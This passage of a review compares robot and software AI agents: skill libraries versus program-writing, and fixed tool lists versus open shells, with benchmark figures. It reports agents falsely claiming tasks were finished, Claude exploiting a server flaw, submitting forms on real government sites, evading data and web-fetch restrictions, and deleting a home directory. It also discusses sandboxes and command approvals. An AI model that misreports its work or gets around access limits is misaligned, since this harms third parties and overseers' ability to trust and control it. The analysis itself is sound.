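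Programs tend to do better than vision-language-action models when the goal changes, although early figures exaggerated the difference. LIBERO-PRO, a version of the benchmark with altered tasks, reported success rates of 0–1% for three of these models when the goal was new. However, its software gave the models the old instruction and scored them on the new goal. When other researchers supplied the right instruction, one of the three models, π0.5, scored between 11% and 61% on different groups of tasks. ASPIRE, a program-writing system, had scored 67% across three of the groups, so it probably still had a much smaller advantage.

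Training demonstrations limit what a robot can do much as a skill library does, but those limits aren't listed anywhere, so someone has to test the robot to find them.

### Moving the gripper one call at a time

General-purpose models can now control a robot arm without a skill library or any robot training. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) tested six of them on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks from LIBERO. At each turn, the model received two camera images and the gripper's position, then called a tool with a new position and angle for the gripper and a command to open or close it.

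Each model attempted 100 episodes at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Success rates ranged from 0% for GPT-6 Luna at every level to 44% for GPT-6 Astra at the highest level. Gemini-4 Argon reached 43%. Across all the models, 50% to 58% of attempts to put two items in a basket succeeded. Only one of 180 attempts to put a mug in a microwave and close the door succeeded, and no model completed either of the two tasks that required placing objects in particular positions on or beside plates.

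The researchers had not listed any object types or behaviours, but they had fixed several other things:

- The gripper could move only within a box about 1.2 metres along each side, in straight lines and at a set speed.
- The model had at most 80 calls per episode.
- The prompt contained eight general rules for handling objects, such as lifting the gripper clear before moving sideways.

These limits ensured that commands were valid, but not that they were correct. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 stayed within the box but still knocked the basket over. The arm also moved, on average, only 64–72% of the distance the models commanded.

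The model gave up in 681 of the 1,400 unsuccessful episodes, so those failures were visible. In another 287, about one in five of the failures, it reported the task finished when it wasn't.

RoboDojo, a harder benchmark, has 42 tabletop tasks for a pair of simulated arms. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.5% on it under similar direct control, higher than all 40 publicly ranked robot policies. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.9%, so most of this ability appeared within a few model releases. Astra's precision was still poor, at 4.0%.

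### The same model with better tools

GPT-6 Astra did much better on RoboDojo when it could write programs. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng et al., 2026) gave it 14 general tools for moving the arms, locating objects and checking the robot's state. One tool finds an object in an image from a short description, and another calculates the object's position, so the model doesn't have to judge distances by eye. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi et al., 2026) supplied a library with no function for picking up or placing anything. To grasp an object, the model writes a few lines of code that locate it, lower and close the gripper, and check how far apart the fingers stopped. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a third system, Auriga, which accepts both direct commands and programs.

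| System using GPT-6 Astra | How the model acts | Episodes per task | Average success on RoboDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Unexpected Robot Policy* | One gripper target per call | 50 | 22.5% |
| Si and colleagues | Programs | 50 | 51.6% |
| Auriga | Direct commands or programs | 150 | 57.7% |
| Gao and colleagues, no task guidance | Programs | About 30 | 69.9% |
| Gao and colleagues, with task guidance | Programs | About 30 | 85.0% |

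The rows are not a controlled comparison of interfaces. Si and colleagues also used more reasoning effort than the direct-control test did and added software that locates objects. Gao and colleagues ran their own evaluation with fewer episodes than the official rules require. These figures are also not comparable with the 44% on LIBERO-10, which has different tasks and uses only one arm.

The last two rows can be compared. The guidance is about a page per task and covers what counts as finished, which steps worked before, and measurements from earlier runs, such as the best height for a grasp. A model drafts each page from records of those runs, and a person reviews it. With guidance, success on precision tasks rose from 52.5% to 86.3%. Eight of the 42 tasks had no guidance in either condition, so the average understates its effect on the rest.

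Gao and colleagues call these pages "skills", but they work very differently from SayCan's. Only three of the 205 pages they wrote for their four benchmarks contain any code, and the model can depart from them. The team had earlier tried something closer to a traditional skill library, in which an agent wrote about 78,000 lines of task-specific tools over 769 rounds of revision. Once frozen, the tools passed only 36% of the episodes on which the agent had developed them.

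### What programs add

Si and colleagues also ran a fairer test of the interface, on 700 task instances from three other simulated benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra called robot functions one at a time in one condition and combined them in Python in the other. It had the same functions in both conditions, including vision-language-action models that it could call as ready-made skills.

| Measure | One call at a time | Programs |
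|---|---|---|
| Success on all 700 instances | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| Model calls per episode, where both succeeded | 17.0 | 8.7 |
| Cost per episode, where both succeeded | $1.63 | $0.74 |

Programs save calls because the model doesn't have to approve every step. In one episode, a single program calculated where to put a bowl, lowered it and let go, which took four calls in the version without programs. Some of the gain in success came from the limit on calls. Of the 96 instances solved only with programs, the other version had run out of calls in 52, and it might have solved some of them with a larger allowance.

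The ready-made skills helped on some tasks but not others. Removing them cut the program-writing agent's success rate on simple kitchen tasks from 86.7% to 65.6%, but barely changed it on a benchmark of two-armed tasks, from 69.2% to 68.8%.

Li and colleagues report a larger effect of programs in Auriga, where removing them reduced successes from 30 out of 30 to 19. The perfect starting score suggests that the cases were not a random sample. If they had been drawn at random from RoboDojo, where Auriga's success rate was 57.7%, the chance of 30 successes would be less than one in ten million. The researchers may have picked cases that the full system had already solved. The full system would probably fail a few such cases on a second run, so the drop of 11 likely overstates the effect of removing the programs.

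### When a mistake can't be undone

Better models seem to need fewer ready-made skills. The clearest sign is from Embodied Skill Bench, another test in the survey. Restricting a weaker model to a library of 250 skills raised its success rate from 11% to 63%, but the same restriction lowered the strongest model's from 92% to 61%. ASPIRE also improved with a better model. Using the same robot functions, its success rate at fitting a nut rose from 9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 98% with Claude Opus 5.

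But a better model can't make up for information it doesn't receive. Si and colleagues' agent never managed to press a button a given number of times, although one trained policy succeeded 96% of the time. They did not analyse each failure, but they note that the agent got no report of whether a press had worked. In an experiment with a real arm, Claude Fable 5 opened a drawer in 10 of 10 trials when its programs could read the force on the arm, and in 4 of 10 when they couldn't. For a door handle, the figures were 10 and 1. Someone had to choose to provide that reading, just as someone would have to tell the heating assistant about an open window.

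Most of these results also come from simulations, where breaking a cup does no harm and the simulated world can pause while the model runs. In one simulated test, GPT-6 Astra's success rose from 28% to 53% when it could start again and return to saved states. A robot in a real kitchen can't return to a saved state. Results on real robots are still encouraging. Gao and colleagues' system completed 76 of 90 attempts at nine tasks. Another system, AMP1, completed 104 of 108 attempts with Claude Opus 5.5 and no prewritten skills for grasping or placing. Without its automatic recovery from robot errors, it completed 94. These counts don't show what happened in the failed attempts, so dropping a block would count the same as dropping a pan of hot oil.

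A robot can also complete its task but cause damage along the way. In a simulated test with obstacles, agents with skills disturbed something in 56–66% of episodes without added safety software, and in about 8% with software called SafeHarness. On a real robot arm, NeSyRo, which checks whether each skill's preconditions hold before using it, took 7 irreversible actions, compared with 53 for Code as Policies. It also completed more tasks, 57.5% compared with 10.6%. Neither result shows how much a stronger model would still gain from the checks.

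Checking the outcome afterwards, as Roblox does with generated games, is a weak substitute because it comes too late to prevent an accident and isn't reliable. When 13 systems judged from images whether a robot had succeeded, the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Developers have therefore loosened the list of skills much further than the limits on movement. Espinola and colleagues let the models attempt anything but kept the box and the fixed speed. Auriga shows the model a preview of each path and stops the arm if it strays too far from that path. Such limits hold whichever model is in control, but they are crude. Someone's hand could also be inside the box that contained the basket, and a program that keeps retrying a failed grasp may endanger someone nearby.

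Some researchers have gone back to predefined behaviours but now have a model write them. In ACE-CaP-0, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real robot arms, with people resetting the scene up to ten times per task. The researchers then froze the programs and ran them without the model, and the programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks. The owner of a frozen program can test it before relying on it, but has to do so on the real robot. One program that the model had developed in simulation, for plugging in a charger, failed in every real trial because the arm couldn't grasp the plug.

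## Software agents with a fixed tool list or an open command line

Developers have to give a robot at least the functions that move its arm. A software agent can often do without purpose-built functions because a computer already has a command line, a text interface for running any installed program. Developers can limit an agent to a list of named tools, or they can give it a shell, such as bash, which carries out typed commands. With a shell, the agent can read and change files, install software, and write and run its own programs, so nobody could list every action available to it.

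### One bug, two routes

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges for delivery when a customer spends exactly 50. The cause is a line in the file delivery.py that tests for "total > 50" instead of "total >= 50", meaning 50 or more.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built an agent with tools for this kind of work. A model could use them to fix the bug in five steps:

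1. The tool "grep_text" searches the project for "free delivery" and finds the line.
2. "read_file" shows the model the whole file.
3. The model calls "edit_file" with the old text, "total > 50", and the new text, "total >= 50".
4. Before saving, software confirms that the file is inside the project, that the model has read all of it, and that the old text occurs exactly once. After saving, it looks for syntax errors and undefined names.
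5. The model runs the shop's tests.

None of the file tools can run a test. To keep the list closed, a developer would have to write another tool for step 5. Fan and colleagues included a shell instead.

With only a shell, the model could change the line and run the tests in one command:

sed -i 's/total > 50/total >= 50/' delivery.py && pytest

Here "sed" replaces the text and "pytest" runs the tests. If the shop had made the same mistake in 30 files, one for each country, a slightly longer command would fix them all, while an agent using the fixed tools would need 30 reads and 30 edits.

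However, the shell makes none of the checks in step 4. If the file says "total>50" without spaces, sed changes nothing and reports no error. The tests may still pass, since they missed the bug before, and the model may then report a repair it never made. "edit_file" would return an error. The file might also use "total > 50" correctly elsewhere, for example to give a free gift only above 50 euros. The sed command would change that line too, whereas "edit_file" changes nothing if it finds two matches. Neither method checks that 50 is the right threshold.

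### Acting through code

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence in favour of code. The researchers tested 17 models on 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing. The models could call a set of tools in JSON, in a fixed text format, or from Python programs, and the Python approach was called CodeAct.

Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest of 12 hotels that list their prices in different currencies. An agent that makes a separate call for each lookup and each conversion needs 24 calls. An agent that writes a program can look up and convert the prices in a loop and pick the lowest, in one action.

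| Model | Code | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Instant | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models. GPT-4 solved 61 tasks with code and 44 with text. Code's advantage tended to be larger for stronger models, although Claude Instant did better with JSON. On tasks that needed only one tool call, most models did about as well with code as with the other formats, or better.

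The test's rules somewhat favoured code. An attempt ended only when the model gave the right answer or had used ten turns, and GPT-4 needed more turns with JSON (7.6 on average) than with code (5.5). A higher turn limit might have narrowed the gap. The researchers had written the tools by hand, so CodeAct mainly gave the models new ways to combine them, as Code as Policies had done for robots.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

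In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) had already given a general reason to expect other methods to overtake hand-built structure. In his account of 70 years of AI, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that uses much more computing power for search or learning overtakes theirs.

Sutton's first example is chess, where the methods that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. He sees the same pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that developers should stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries" and build in only methods that can discover such things. His warning applies to a fixed ontology,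 which builds in ideas of this kind.

But a tool list can both guide a model's work, for instance by making it read a file before changing it, and limit what the model is able to do. The chess programs that won relied less on human advice about good moves, but they still chose only from the legal moves. Sutton's history is a reason to expect the guidance to lose value as models improve. It has little bearing on the limits, because his examples concern how well programs perform, not what they should be allowed to do.

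People also designed the shell's commands decades ago, and models have learned them from their training data. Giving an agent a shell instead of special tools therefore replaces a structure built for that agent with an older, more general one.

### Vercel's data agent

Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes such a replacement. Vercel hosts websites and AI applications, and its internal agent, d0, answers employees' questions about company data. The old version had 17 tools, for jobs such as finding a path between two tables or checking a query's syntax. Vercel's engineers had expected the model to make bad joins and invent table names. They later kept the tool that runs SQL and replaced the other 16 with a shell, using Claude Opus 4.5.

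| Measure | Specialised tools | Shell and SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful queries | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |
| Average steps | About 12 | About 7 |

These results come from five queries. The rise from 80% to 100% is one more success, and an agent with a true success rate of 80% would get all five right about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

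The gain in speed is more convincing. Much of it came from one query, which the old agent failed after 724 seconds and the new one answered in 141. On the other four, the old agent still averaged about 163 seconds and the new one about 62. The old agent's reported average of 12 steps must leave something out, because the failed query alone took 100 steps, and five queries averaging 12 would take only 60. Vercel also has a commercial interest, since the new agent runs on products it sells.

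Vercel opened the agent's list of actions but kept the ontology, a fixed description of the data that people had written as a semantic layer. The agent still depended on this layer, and used the shell to read its files as documentation before writing its own SQL. Vercel credits the result to the quality of these files, and warns that with undocumented joins and confusing names, the same design would only produce bad queries faster.

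### SQL and the shell on structured data

In January 2026, Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI, published a test it had run with Vercel (Braintrust, 2026). Goyal's *Testing if "bash is all you need"* describes three agents that answered questions about GitHub issues (reports of software problems) and pull requests (proposed changes). One agent queried a database in SQL, another had a shell and the same data as files, and the third could only search and read those files.

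| Agent | Accuracy | Average tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | 45 seconds |
| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | 401 seconds |
| Search and read only | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | 126 seconds |

One of the simpler questions was how many open issues mentioned "security". A database can answer it with one short query, but the shell agent had to work through 68,000 files. It wrote elaborate chains of commands that are rare in ordinary agent work, but they did not make it more accurate.

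These first scores exaggerate the gap. Some commands that should have taken milliseconds timed out, the shell agent had no description of how the files were organised, and five questions were ambiguous or had wrong expected answers. Goyal writes that the gap "narrowed considerably" after corrections, but he gives no new score for the shell alone. An agent with both a shell and the database became the most reliable, because it checked its SQL results against the files. It used about twice as many tokens as the SQL agent.

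Vercel's result is compatible with this one, since d0 read definitions through its shell and got the figures with SQL. The test also doesn't show that a short list of actions is better, because the SQL agent could write any query. Its advantage was that the issues were already sorted into tables, whereas the shell agent had to work out the structure.

### Four models with and without the tools

Vercel tested one model on five queries, so we can't tell from its result whether other models would also do better with fewer tools. Fan and colleagues provided much better evidence in September 2026. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral's Medium 3.5 (128 billion).

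They used SWE-Bench Verified, which has 500 real GitHub issues that the agent has to resolve by changing a project's code, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that the agent carries out on the command line. In both conditions, the models had a shell, a tool for keeping a plan and one for retrieving earlier output. In one condition, they also had seven tools for handling files, searching and fetching web pages.

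| Model and benchmark | Success with tools and shell | Success with shell only | Cost per task, with tools / shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B, SWE-Bench | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 / $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B, SWE-Bench | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 / $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B, SWE-Bench | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 / $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, SWE-Bench | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 / $1.72 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, Terminal-Bench | 13.5% | 3.4% | $0.14 / $0.02 |
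| Nemotron-3 120B, Terminal-Bench | 28.1% | 23.6% | $0.28 / $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B, Terminal-Bench | 44.9% | 50.6% | $2.43 / $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, Terminal-Bench | 37.1% | 43.8% | $2.22 / $2.75 |

Within the Nemotron family, the tools helped the smallest model a lot, helped the middle one slightly, and held back the largest. Embodied Skill Bench showed a similar pattern for robots with a skill library.

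The smallest model failed partly because it kept making the kinds of tool calls it had learned in training instead of writing shell commands. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only attempts ended after it had called tools that weren't available. The largest model used the shell to do more in each call. On SWE-Bench, it made 32% fewer calls than it did with the tools, and its largest edit was typically 54 lines long instead of 18. The cost per task fell by about half.

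Strong models can still depend on tools, as Mistral did on SWE-Bench. It scored slightly higher than the largest Nemotron with tools, but its score fell 23 points without them, while the Nemotron's rose almost four. On Terminal-Bench, however, Mistral scored nearly seven points higher with the shell alone.

Fan and colleagues attribute this reversal to the kind of task. Even when Mistral had every tool, it used the shell for 71.9% of its actions on Terminal-Bench, compared with 40.4% on SWE-Bench, so removing the other tools took away less of what it used on Terminal-Bench. This is a better explanation of why Mistral lost nothing on that benchmark than of why it gained. The gain was six tasks out of 89, each attempted once, and could be due to chance, as could the largest Nemotron's gain of five tasks on the same benchmark. On SWE-Bench, that Nemotron's gain of 18 tasks out of 500 and Mistral's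 much larger loss were both statistically significant by the researchers' test.

### Attempts that never changed a file

Most of Mistral's loss on SWE-Bench came from attempts in which it didn't change any code. It ended 1.2% of attempts without editing a file when it had the tools, and 32.8% when it had only the shell. Among the attempts in which it edited a file, its success rate was nearly the same, at 69% with the tools and 68% without. The smallest Nemotron ended 27.8% of attempts without an edit when it had the tools, and 75.4% when it had only the shell. Its success rate in the remaining attempts was 35% with the tools and 41% without.

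The attempts that reached an edit may have been on easier problems, so these rates don't prove that the models repair code equally well with and without the tools. But they suggest that the tools did more to get the model to start a repair than to improve the repair itself. If so, other methods might provide part of the benefit without a tool list, for example training a model to use the shell or adding software that tells it to continue when it stops too early.

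The planning tool gave a similar result. Fan and colleagues required the models to write a to-do list and keep it up to date, which raised the smallest model's success on SWE-Bench from 13.6% to 25.2%. The largest model's success fell slightly, from 67.8% to 65.8%, but its cost per task fell from $3.31 to $2.33, mainly because the model spent less time rechecking finished work.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having more tools, because the file tools came with their own instructions and automatic error checks, which the shell-only agent lacked. More importantly, the models had a shell in both conditions. Fan and colleagues' results therefore show when it is useful to add ready-made tools to an open command line, but not what a developer would lose by replacing the command line with a closed list of tools.

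### What an open command line can reach

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, find that developers increasingly let models act through code instead of fixed function calls, but also build explicit stages, guardrails and human approvals around the models.

A shell needs different limits from a tool. The tool "edit_file" can change one file inside the project, so its author can say in advance what it might do. Fan and colleagues describe the shell's possible effects as "anything the command does", including network calls and installing software. Developers therefore can't prove rules about it as they can for approved actions.

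One approach is to sort commands by their wording. Fan and colleagues' software refuses a few destructive commands, such as one that deletes a whole folder, and runs a few harmless ones without asking. Everything else needs approval. But a command's wording may not show what it will do. A command that deletes whatever folder a variable names may remove a temporary folder or all of a person's work, depending on the variable's value. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss of the home directory to a collision between variables.

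The alternative is to limit what the shell can reach. Vercel ran d0's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and Fan and colleagues gave each task its own container, which serves the same purpose. A model can run any program in a container without touching the files outside it. The protection is weaker if the container is connected to the internet, because the model can then act on other people's computers.

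Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases of this kind, in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data access, and evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and that it has notified each agency.

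The web-fetching case involved a named tool, not a shell. Putting a tool on a fixed list restricts the model very little if the tool accepts almost any web address. The developer also has to restrict the values the tool accepts and check where each request actually goes.

More capable models still need such limits. They are less likely to change the wrong line of code, the kind of mistake that "edit_file" helps to prevent, but finding a way around a restriction also takes ability. Anthropic's report doesn't give rates for different models, so it doesn't show whether stronger ones get around restrictions more or less often.

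*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations. Like the box around the robot's gripper, this limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and the model can still run programs inside the test environment. However, these evaluations can no longer test how Claude behaves on live websites, which many of its users will want it to visit.
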